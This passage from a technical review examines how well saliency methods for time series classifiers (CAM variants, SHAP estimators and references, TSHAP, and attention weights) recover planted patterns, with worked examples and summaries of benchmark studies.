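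Even the good Type 2 scores leave some doubt about whether dCAM detected the coincidence. The mask marks the two coinciding patterns, but a map that highlighted every planted pattern, coinciding or not, could score just as well on this class. With 60 channels, dCAM scored 0.34 on ShapesAll even though dResNet was only 61% accurate, which suggests that dCAM can do something like this. To test whether the network relied on the coincidence, one could move one of the two patterns to another time and check whether the prediction changes.

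Boniol and colleagues call dCAM the only viable CAM-based method for multivariate series. That is fair for tasks that require comparing channels, at least up to about 20 channels. Serramazza and colleagues later got mixed results. dCAM trailed SHAP on box data in 2023, but in 2024 it matched the mask best on a network trained on series with faster waves.

### CAM variants since 2025

Recent synthetic tests on time series have often left out CAM. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) built four multichannel datasets with planted patterns and distractors, and compared their network's explanations with those from eight attribution methods and with random scores. They mention Grad-CAM in their review of earlier work but did not test it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also left CAM out of their time series test. Their classifier was a successor of ROCKET, so it lacked the trained convolutional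 layers that CAM normally explains.

In *Few Labels are all you need*, Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025) tested CAM on real smart meter recordings of households' total power draw. Separate sensors recorded when each appliance was on, so the correct answers were known. The team trained several convolutional networks to detect whether an appliance was used at any point during a long period. When the networks detected the appliance, the team combined the networks' CAMs and processed the result further to estimate when it was running.

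This system, CamAL, was up to twice as accurate at locating appliances as competing methods trained with the same number of labels. This is encouraging evidence that CAM can find the right time steps in single-channel series. However, CamAL uses a group of networks and extra processing, so the result may not hold for a single CAM. The sensors also record only when an appliance was on, so their data can't confirm which part of its cycle the networks used.

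*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used images of circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds that carried no information about the class. The networks were about 99% accurate. To check which maskless scores could be trusted, the researchers measured how closely each one tracked the match between the map and the known shape. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence a network loses when given only the highlighted parts, tracked the match worst. A meaningless map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere did about as well on Average Drop as real CAMs.

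The same paper also addresses blur in the maps. In image networks, the last feature maps may have only 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 pixel image, while earlier layers have finer but noisier maps. RefineCAM multiplies the coarse map by finer ones, keeping detail only where the coarse map is also high. It beat existing methods on ARCC, a score that Domeniconi and colleagues devised themselves. ARCC reflected how well maps matched the shapes better than the other scores did, but it also rewards compact maps, and multiplying maps tends to make them more compact whether or not they become more faithful. Long time series have the same trade-off between coarse and noisy layers, so RefineCAM is worth testing on long series with a planted segment.

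## SHAP values over time

SHAP in its general form needs only the model's outputs, so it can explain any classifier, including recurrent networks and ROCKET, whereas CAM requires a convolutional network. However, the experimenter must choose what replaces the hidden parts of a series and run the model many times for each explanation.

Let F be the set of inputs, which can be single time points, cells or whole segments. For any subset S of F, let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in S have their true values and all the others have reference values. The SHAP value of input i is

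φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output when i is revealed after the inputs in S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that no other additive scores have the same three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the reference. Missing inputs score zero. If the model changes so that revealing an input adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other inputs are already revealed, that input's score does not fall. These properties do not guarantee that the highest scores lie inside a planted segment.

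### Either segment or both

Suppose a series has three segments. A and B each contain the planted pattern, and C contains only background. One network outputs 1 if it finds the pattern in either A or B, and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 1 only if it finds the pattern in both. The reference values contain no pattern. The SHAP value of A is then as follows:

| Already revealed | Weight | Change from revealing A, either is enough | Change from revealing A, both needed |
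|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B has the same value as A by symmetry, and C has a value of 0 because revealing it never changes the output. Both networks therefore get the same map, with 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. This map doesn't show that replacing A alone would leave the first network's output at 1 but lower the second's to 0.

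When either segment is enough, occlusion would give both A and B a score of zero, the problem with redundant inputs that Zhou and colleagues pointed out. SHAP shares the credit between them, so its recall against the mask suffers less. But for the same reason, high recall doesn't show that the network needed the whole planted pattern.

A score for the pair, v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅), can separate the two cases. It is −1 when either segment alone is enough and +1 when both are necessary.

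SHAP does worse if the network outputs 1 only when exactly one of the two segments contains the pattern. For a series with the pattern in both, revealing either segment raises the output by 1 if the other is still hidden and lowers it by 1 if the other is already visible. These changes cancel when SHAP averages them, so the map is zero everywhere, even though the two segments together determined the output.

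In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 methods on short sequences whose classes follow from AND, OR and exclusive-or rules. They added irrelevant inputs and checked whether a method scored any necessary input below an irrelevant one. On networks with perfect test accuracy, KernelSHAP, a common SHAP estimator, made this mistake in 45% of sequences, averaged over the two classes. Integrated gradients, the best method, made it in 26%. Every method had difficulty with exclusive-or rules.

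An exact SHAP value is zero for any input the model ignores. Some of KernelSHAP's mistakes may therefore come from estimation error, and others from networks that respond slightly to irrelevant inputs without changing their predictions, as Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest. They also tested SHAP-IQ, which scores pairs of inputs. It did no better (52%), but they kept only the highest pair score for each input, which discards much of the information the pairs add.

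### Estimates for long series

The exact formula requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. Three segments have 8 subsets, twenty have about a million, and 100 time points have about 10³⁰. At a billion outputs per second, 100 time points would take about 40 trillion years. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), brute-force computation could handle at most 20 inputs in 20 seconds.

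Permutation sampling follows the definition of SHAP values most closely. The program draws a random order, starts from the reference series, reveals the inputs one by one and records each change in output. It repeats this for many orders and averages each input's changes. In the example with three segments, revealing A changes the output by 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an average over 100 orders typically differs from the true value by about 0.05. For a series of 1,000 time points, 100 orders require about 100,000 model evaluations.

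KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It draws random subsets, computes the output for each, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which inputs were visible. Each subset of s inputs out of M has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten segments, a subset with one visible segment has a weight of 0.1, while a subset with five has a weight of about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of this regression are the SHAP values if it includes every subset. With a sample of subsets they are estimates, and the regression needs at least as many outputs as there are inputs to be solvable at all. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), drawing each subset together with its complement makes KernelSHAP much more accurate.

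Both estimators usually fill in the hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the visible values, so this shortcut is correct only if the inputs are independent, which time points rarely are. If neighbouring values have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Replacing one of them with a value from another series raises this to 1.41. Hiding scattered time points therefore fills a smooth series with jumps that were absent from the training data. Using a single average reference instead of many samples adds the assumption that the model is linear.

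Gradient SHAP is much faster for neural networks because one gradient calculation covers all inputs. It draws a reference series b and a random point on the straight line from b to the actual series x, and averages

(x_i − b_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

over many draws. With only one reference, this is an estimate of integrated gradients, as *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) explains. The version in the software library Captum also adds random noise to the series. Captum's *attribution algorithms* page says the result approximates SHAP values if the inputs are independent and the model is linear between the series and the reference.

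Gradient SHAP can differ from SHAP values when the model is not linear. For example, suppose the output is a²b, and a and b both rise from 0 in the reference to 1 in the series. Each input has a SHAP value of 0.5, because the output is 0 unless both are present. Gradient SHAP without noise gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b, because the output is more sensitive to a than to b along the line from the reference to the series.

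DeepSHAP also uses the structure of the network. It compares the activations for the series with those for the reference, and passes the difference in output back through the layers, using simple rules to share it among each layer's inputs. Lundberg and Lee derived this method by assuming independent inputs and a linear network. Their version used the average input as its only reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) showed that the right way to use several references is to explain the series against each one separately and average the results.

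A poor benchmark score for "SHAP" may therefore come from the estimator. When the number of segments is small, an experimenter can check this by computing the exact Shapley values for a few series.

### When the reference hides the planted segment

For a linear model with weights w_i and independent inputs, SHAP values have a simple form:

φ_i = w_i · (x_i − r_i),

where r_i is the average reference value. An input that equals its reference value scores zero, however large its weight.

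This can make a planted segment disappear. Suppose the background is noise around a level of 2, and class A series drop to 0 at time points 41 to 60, as if a sensor had failed. Half of the training series are class A, and the other half are class B, which has no drop. A network computes the class A score as 2 minus the average of those 20 points, so each point has a weight of −0.05. The score is about 2 for class A and 0 for class B. The table shows the map for a class A series under four references.

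| Reference | Value at points 41–60 | Score of the reference series | SHAP value per planted point | Sum over the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the series itself | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Mean of all training series | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Class B series, on average | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |

With a zero reference, the planted segment gets no credit. Hiding it replaces zeros with zeros, and the reference series looks like a perfect example of class A. In practice, the map would show noise. For example, a planted point with a value of 0.1 would score −0.005, while a background point with a value of 2 and a stray weight of 0.005 would score 0.01.

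Grad-CAM failed on Frick and colleagues' fourth dataset, which also had segments that dropped to zero. SHAP would fail on such data for a different reason, and using a different reference could fix that failure.

Standardising the data doesn't remove the problem, because zero then equals the mean and segments with values close to the mean are at risk. A sine wave centred on the mean would have a gap in its map wherever it crosses the mean.

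Averages also cause problems when the class depends on variability. A network may recognise a segment because it varies unusually little, but a constant reference varies even less, whatever its value. The mean of many training series has nearly the same problem. Averaging 1,000 series of independent noise reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.03, so the mean series varies far less than any real one. Samples of actual background avoid this, but the model has to run for every sample.

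Zeros can also be informative to classifiers trained on real data. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, trained ROCKET on 49 real two-class datasets and gave each model a series of zeros. In 42 cases, the model assigned one class a probability above 95%. They recommend a reference with an average probability close to 50%, so that the SHAP values explain why the model leans towards one class.

That default is sensible, but it isn't always right for a planted segment. If class A has a bump and class B has only noise, plain noise is the natural reference for explaining the bump, and a good network will confidently assign that noise to class B. The experimenter should choose the reference to suit the mask, because it determines what the map is compared with.

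*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared zeros with the training mean as the SHAP reference on five real datasets. The two usually performed about equally well. Where they clearly differed, the study favours the mean, though its tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For a ROCKET successor on a dataset of hand movements, the mean scored better on one perturbation test and zeros on another. The first test may have favoured the mean because it replaces values with the average series of another class, which resembles the mean reference. None of the datasets had a planted segment against which to check the two references. Random training series did slightly better than either in preliminary tests, but took much longer.

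*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) measured how much maps change with the choice of background series. It explained one series from each of four datasets ten times, using a different background set each time. KernelSHAP's maps changed the most, while methods that scored longer windows were fairly stable. One series per dataset is little evidence. A stable map can also be wrong. For example, a zero reference never varies, but the map it produces always misses the silent sensor.

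### Segments and their boundaries

Grouping time points into segments makes the calculation feasible and keeps neighbouring values together. Ten segments have only 1,024 subsets, so SHAP values can be computed exactly. Grouping helps less when there are many channels. Ten segments in each of 12 ECG leads make 120 inputs, which have too many subsets for an exact calculation, so the SHAP values have to be estimated.

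The drawback of computing SHAP values per segment is that all time points in a segment get the same score. Suppose a series has 100 time points in ten equal segments, and the planted pattern covers points 36 to 65. The pattern fills two segments and half of each of two others. A map that highlights all four has a precision of 75%, and a map that highlights only the two full segments has a recall of 67%. The best possible map on these segments has an average precision of about 0.92. If a 30-point pattern starts at a random point, it lines up with the segment boundaries in only 8 of 71 possible positions.

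Serramazza and colleagues' box data did not have this problem, because a block-averaged map could score perfectly on it only if the box lined up with the blocks. A fair comparison with CAM or attention weights should either average every map over the same segments, as Serramazza and colleagues did, or report the best score the segments allow.

Boundaries can also change how the network responds. Cutting through a plateau and replacing half of it with background creates a new jump at the cut. If the network detects plateaus by their jumps, it may respond to the remaining half as it would to a complete plateau. Both halves then get credit, but they would also get credit if the network needed the full length, as in the example of A and B. Repeating the calculation with the boundaries shifted by half a segment would show how much the map depends on their position.

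*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* compared equal segments with seven algorithms that place boundaries where they detect changes in each series. Equal segments usually matched or beat the alternatives in perturbation tests, and the number of segments mattered more than the algorithm.

Segments of unequal length also need a correction. If a segment of 40 time points has a SHAP value of 0.4 and one of 5 points has a value of 0.3, copying these values to every point ranks the long segment higher. Dividing each value by the segment's length gives 0.01 and 0.06 per point, which reverses the order, and the point values still add up to the original total. In the same study, this division improved the scores of most maps with unequal segments and made almost no difference for equal ones.

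Other recent methods still try to find better segment boundaries. *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (Skandali, 2026) places them at detected change points and then splits the most important segments further. *ShapeX* (2025) learns short shapes that help separate the classes and computes Shapley values for the segments where they occur. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with small equal segments, scores them with integrated gradients instead of SHAP, and merges neighbours partly according to how the model responds.

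When the planted segment is a plateau, its edges are the most obvious change points in the series, so change-point segmentation may find the mask's exact borders without using the network. Tests with plateaus should therefore repeat the explanation on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the precision comes from the segmentation.

### TSHAP on planted sine waves

Le Nguyen and Ifrim's own method, TSHAP, slides a window along the series and treats it as one input and everything else as the other. With two inputs, the Shapley formula reduces to

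φ(w) = ½ · [f(x) − f(x without w) + f(w alone) − f(reference)],

where reference values replace whatever is hidden. Each time point's score is the average over all windows that contain it, after dividing each window's value by its length. A series of 200 time points with windows of 20 and steps of 5 has 37 windows, so one explanation takes 76 outputs per reference series.

The values are exact only for this division into two parts. If a class requires three segments together, the full formula gives each segment 1/3, but a window that covers one of them gets 0.5, because hiding any one removes the whole output. The scores can therefore add up to more than the difference they are meant to explain.

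To test the method, Le Nguyen and Ifrim inserted two stretches of sine wave into a silent series of 200 time points. A series belongs to the positive class if the two frequencies add up to more than 60. The dataset has 30 training series and 30 test series. They wrote the model by hand instead of training a network. It counts the cycles in each stretch and adds up the estimated frequencies, so there is no doubt that it uses the planted segments.

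The correct score for each point is its stretch's frequency minus 30, or zero outside both stretches. Cosine similarity measures how closely each map matches these scores. It is 1 if the two are identical up to scale, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table also shows how confidently the model classified each reference.

| Reference for TSHAP | Cosine similarity | Average probability of the reference's predicted class | Seconds for 30 series |
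|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.17 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mean of training series | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Mean of the two class means | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| All training series | 0.91 | 0.62 | 5.95 |
| Two sine waves of frequency 30 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The zero reference fails badly. A series of zeros has no cycles, so the model firmly classifies it as negative. When the series being explained is also negative, the two outputs are nearly the same, and SHAP has almost no difference to distribute.

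But the ground truth already contains a reference, because subtracting 30 from each frequency amounts to comparing the series with two waves of frequency 30. That reference was therefore bound to do well. In a related test, the model's output was the sum of the frequencies itself, Le Nguyen and Ifrim defined the correct scores relative to zero, and the zero reference reached 0.92. The table is therefore good evidence that the reference has to match the intended comparison, but weaker evidence in favor of any particular reference.

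TSHAP was also compared with other methods, with the training series as the reference. WindowSHAP applies KernelSHAP to windows. TSHAP ROI merges neighbouring high-scoring windows into one region and rescores it.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | Seconds for 30 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 5.95 (both TSHAP versions) |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 5.95 (both TSHAP versions) |
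| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 9.32 |
| WindowSHAP, fixed windows | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 533.99 |
| Permutation sampling, ten segments | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 7.86 |
| Feature ablation, ten segments | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The sliding-window maps have low precision mostly because of blur. Any nonzero score counts as highlighted here, and it must have the correct sign. Random scores have the correct sign half the time, so their precision of 0.19 implies that the sine waves cover about 38% of each series, or roughly 38 time points per wave. A window of 20 points can spread a score up to 19 points beyond each end of a wave, which alone would lower precision to about 50%. A metric based on ranking would penalise these faint edges less.

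Fixed windows, permutation sampling and feature ablation all scored ten segments, and their results are almost identical, although running times ranged from less than half a second to nearly nine minutes. The choice of segments evidently mattered more than the estimator. Feature ablation isn't a SHAP method, so its success suggests that this task has few of the interactions between segments for which SHAP's averaging over subsets would help. The test also can't show how the methods perform when a trained network responds erratically to unfamiliar series.

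In a test on five real datasets with a trained successor to ROCKET, sliding-window TSHAP had the best average perturbation score, 0.213, compared with 0.091 for permutation sampling and 0.027 for random scores. The two versions of TSHAP took seven minutes combined, while WindowSHAP with fixed windows took more than five hours. However, on one dataset, random scores beat five of the nine methods, including sliding-window TSHAP. The test also replaced the highest-scored points with zeros, which ROCKET had treated as strong evidence for a class in 42 of 49 datasets.

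## Attention weights as importance scores

Attention weights take even less computation to obtain than a CAM and require no gradients, reference values or extra runs of the model. However, converting them into a saliency map is difficult.

### Three sources of weights

Every attention mechanism covered here gives each position t a raw score e_t and converts the raw scores into weights with the softmax function:

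α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_k exp(e_k).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the total is fixed, a weight is meaningful only relative to the others. A weight of 0.05 is half the average in a series of 10 time points and five times the average in a series of 100.

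A network with attention pooling summarizes its vectors over time as a weighted sum, s = Σ_t α_t h_t, instead of averaging them or taking only the last one. Here h_t is the vector at time point t and α_t is its attention weight. The network computes the class scores from s. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) gives the usual formula for the raw scores used to compute the weights, e_t = vᵀ tanh(W_h h_t + W_q q), where v and the two matrices are learned and q is a query vector. Each time point has one weight, so the weights already have the shape of a saliency map.

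Self-attention, the mechanism in transformers, gives each position its own set of weights over all positions. The network computes a query vector and a key vector for each position. The raw score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A series of 100 time points therefore has a matrix of 10,000 weights. Each attention head produces its own matrix, and each layer has several heads in parallel, so a transformer with three layers of eight heads computes 240,000 weights for one prediction.

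Input-cell attention comes before the recurrent part of an LSTM. At each step, it feeds the LSTM weighted mixtures of all the time points so far, rather than only the current one as in an ordinary LSTM. Information from an early segment can then reach the last step directly, without passing through every update in between. Ismail and colleagues' benchmark includes an LSTM of this kind, but they explain it with attribution methods and don't use its attention weights as importance scores.

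### From an attention matrix to one score per time point

In a self-attention matrix, row i contains the weights that position i uses to collect content, and column j shows how much each position takes from j. Every row sums to 1, so row sums can't serve as importance scores. Experimenters usually average the matrices of all heads in a layer and then sum or average each column. If the network has a dedicated summary position, its row in the last layer is a more natural choice.

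Averaging treats all heads alike, although Schwenke and Atzmueller cite research in which several heads could be removed without loss of accuracy. They add that it is unclear how to read or combine the matrices of different layers.

An example with three time points and two layers shows how much the combination can matter. In the first layer, points 1 and 2 keep only their own content, while point 3 takes 80% from point 1 and 20% from itself. In the second layer, every point takes 10% from point 1, 10% from point 2 and 80% from point 3.

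The second layer's columns make point 3 look most important. But by then, most of the content at point 3 came from point 1. A method called attention rollout tries to account for this by tracing the mixing back to the input:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one matrix A per layer.
2. Replace A with (A + I)/2, where I is the identity matrix. A transformer adds each layer's attention output to the vector that was already at the position, and this step treats the two as equal shares.
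3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with later layers on the left.
4. Average the columns of the product, or take the row of the summary position.

| Reduction | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column averages, last layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Column averages, mean of both layers | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Rollout | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

If point 1 were the only planted point, rollout would rank it first and the other two reductions would not. A published score for "attention" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which reduction it used. Rollout is still a rough approximation, because it leaves out everything else the layers do to the vectors and assumes the equal shares in step 2.

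The scores can also be coarser than the mask. PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting, combines short runs of time points into patches, often 16 at a time, so all 16 get the same score. Another forecasting transformer, iTransformer, turns each channel into a single vector, so its attention matrix has a row and a column for each channel and no time axis.

Most other designs have the opposite limitation and can't distinguish channels. Schwenke and Atzmueller built their methods for single-channel series and tested them on multichannel series by joining the channels end to end. A few clinical networks have separate weights for channels. The best known is RETAIN, which computes weights over both time steps and individual features, according to *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

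### Why a weight is not a contribution

With attention pooling and a single linear output layer, it is easy to calculate what each time point adds to a class score. If w is the vector of output weights for the class, the score is

z = w · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (w · h_t).

Each time point contributes its attention weight multiplied by its class score, w · h_t. Suppose three time points have the weights from the softmax example and the class scores below.

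| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score for class A | 0 | 2 | −1 | |
| Contribution to class A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score for class B | 1 | −1 | 0 | |
| Contribution to class B | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The network predicts class A. Point 1 has the largest attention weight, but it adds nothing to the score for class A and 0.6 to the score for class B, so it counts against the prediction. Point 2 supplies all the positive evidence for class A. The attention map is the same for both classes because the weights don't depend on which class the experimenter wants to explain. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show that point 3 lowered the score for class A.

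Point 1 still affects the score for class A because it takes 60% of the total weight, which reduces the contribution from point 2. If the network left point 1 out and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, they would become 0.75 and 0.25, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 1.25. An occlusion test would therefore show that point 1 is influential even though its own contribution is zero.

The contributions, which are the attention weights multiplied by the class scores, take almost no computation. If all the weights were equal, the contributions would be the CAM divided by the number of time points, so they are a kind of weighted CAM. An experimenter with a mask can score both the weights and the contributions against it. The next section reports how attention pooling did on the synthetic dataset WebTraffic.

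### Weights on vectors that already mix time points

Even the contributions belong to the vectors h_t, which may hold information from other time points. In an LSTM, h_t depends on all earlier time points, and in a bidirectional LSTM it depends on the whole series. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) notes that attention weights in recurrent models therefore cannot be assigned directly to individual observations.

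An attention map can score badly against a mask even when the network works correctly. Suppose the planted segment covers points 41 to 60 of 100, and an LSTM detects the pattern only once it is complete. The LSTM keeps the result in its state, so every vector from point 60 onwards contains the information needed to classify the series. Attention pooling could put all its weight on points 61 to 100 and classify every series correctly, yet the map would have a precision of 0%.

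Deeper layers of a transformer have the same problem, as the rollout example showed. Tests on text models fit this account. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) measured importance by leaving out one item at a time and found that attention correlated more strongly with the importance of the network's intermediate vectors than with the importance of the input words.

Some clinical models avoid the problem by applying attention directly to the inputs. *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* weights the input variables of an LSTM, and describes this as atypical because most attention mechanisms work with processed vectors. Each weight then refers to a known input, but it still doesn't measure how much that input contributed to the prediction.

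### The 2019 dispute

The best-known debate over whether attention weights explain predictions concerns text classifiers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Its main model was a bidirectional LSTM with attention pooling.

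To test the first condition, they compared the weights with gradients using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for identical rankings. Across the classes of seven text classification datasets, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Comparing the weights with the effect of leaving out one word at a time gave similar correlations, from 0.05 to 0.44.

When they also replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This comparison is the most useful part of the paper for time series because it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from vectors mixing information from different positions.

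For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative film review, they replaced the original weights, which highlighted "waste", with weights that highlighted "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that it is misleading to highlight heavily weighted words as the reason for a prediction.

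Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second experiment. They argued that weights inserted from outside are not an explanation the network could have produced, because it learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. With 179 words in an average film review and a single output, many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only possible one.

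They proposed four tests. The first retrains the LSTM with equal weights on all positions to check whether it needs attention. The second trains eight networks from different random seeds to measure how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied little on a set of short film-review sentences (SST) but a lot on hospital notes from patients without diabetes, so finding very different adversarial weights for those notes is less impressive.

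The third test gives fixed weights from elsewhere to a simple network that processes each word on its own. If the LSTM's weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trains a whole LSTM to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. Such networks exist, but their weights differ less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace found. The table gives F1 scores, with the simple network's in the last three columns.

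| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Equal weights | Original LSTM's weights | Adversarial LSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
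| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

On the last three datasets, the LSTM did almost as well with equal attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets for this reason and kept SST as a borderline case. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, but these are weaker evidence against attention weights as importance scores if the network could do almost as well without learning them.

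The original LSTM's attention weights helped the simple network on all four remaining datasets. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of them but just as good on anemia, so the anemia result is no reason to prefer the original weights.

This third test measures whether the weights mark informative words, which is close to what a ground-truth mask measures. It doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. Jain and Wallace were asking what the model based its predictions on, so the two papers partly address different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's result gives some reason to think attention could match a mask, but Jain and Wallace's correlations are a reason not to assume that it explains the prediction.

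*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) later objected to the correlations because Kendall's τ also counts the order of the many words with very low weights, which is mostly noise. This affects AUC-PR less, because the order of the background points among themselves doesn't change the score. The same paper trained an LSTM to keep its vectors more distinct from one another. Its attention agreed better with gradients, with an average relative increase of 65% in Pearson correlation, which again suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem.

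### Making attention necessary in a planted test

Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test is easy to run on synthetic series, and the experimenter can design the data so that attention is needed. Suppose that the network computes one number per time point, and that these numbers are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In class A, the numbers are higher by 1 in a segment of k points at a fixed position. With equal weights over n points, a cut-off halfway between the class averages gives an accuracy of Φ(k / (2√n)).

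For a 30-point segment, that is 93% in a series of 100 points but only 68% in a series of 1,000. Putting all the weight on the segment gives 99.7% in both cases. Training therefore strongly favors concentrated weights when a short segment sits in a long series, but only weakly in the 30-in-100 layout common in synthetic tests. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not published results. An LSTM or transformer could still avoid the problem by spreading the segment's content to other positions before pooling.

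### A thousand clinical models

There is less evidence on time series than on text. Of three relevant studies from 2025, one concerns classification but has no planted ground truth. The other two have it but concern forecasting, where the network predicts future values instead of a class.

The classification study, *When Attention Fails* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025), used clinical time series with many variables for two tasks, predicting death and sorting patients by severity. Yadav and Subbian trained 1,000 variants of one attention-based LSTM, each from a different random start, and compared their attention weights on the same patients. The weights differed significantly between variants, and plots showed no consistent focus on the same variables at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is an unreliable explanation for clinical decisions.

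A thousand runs is far more than Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight. Instability alone is a good reason not to show a doctor the weights from a single network, but it doesn't prove the weights are unfaithful. As with Arends and colleagues' retrained ECG networks, the variants may rely on different evidence, since patient records contain many overlapping signs of severe illness.

A planted segment could resolve this. If the data contained a single short cue, every network passed the removal tests, and the attention weights were still highest in different places, the variation could not come from different evidence. Zhou and colleagues came close to this test with beer reviews, and attention did badly.

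A newer benchmark, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), is more favourable to attention. It compared explanation methods across several clinical tasks and architectures, and found attention to be an efficient and faithful basis for explanations "when leveraged properly", while KernelSHAP was too slow to be feasible. The qualification matters because faithful explanations derived from attention need not be the raw weights. The clinical tasks have no planted ground truth either.

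### Forecasting transformers that barely need attention

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, tested whether forecasting transformers use their attention weights at all by replacing the attention matrix in four ways. Equal weights mix all positions regardless of content. An identity matrix lets each position keep only its own content. A matrix of zeros removes the attention output. A fixed matrix, learned in training but identical for every series, left the forecasting errors largely unchanged. The table gives some of the errors for the other three replacements (mean squared error, lower is better). ETTh1 contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and Timer is a large pretrained model.

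| Model and dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Identity | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
| PatchTST, weather | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Timer, electricity use | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Timer, road traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.397 | 0.394 |

PatchTST forecast slightly better without learned attention. Timer's forecasts got 13–17% worse when its positions could no longer exchange content, but only about 2% worse when the attention weights were made equal. Timer evidently needed to combine content across positions, but the particular weights it had learned mattered little. A heat map of the learned weights would therefore explain little about either model's forecasts.

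The paper's evidence is narrower than it looks, because its detailed results for PatchTST and iTransformer are identical to the last digit. That is implausible for two such different designs, so they should count as one result. One exception to the paper's findings is Lag-Llama, another large pretrained model, whose error on solar power data rose from 0.381 to 0.489 with equal weights.

The degeneration is not inherent in transformers. When Liang and colleagues set equal attention weights in all eight blocks of a trained image classification transformer, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 33.4%.

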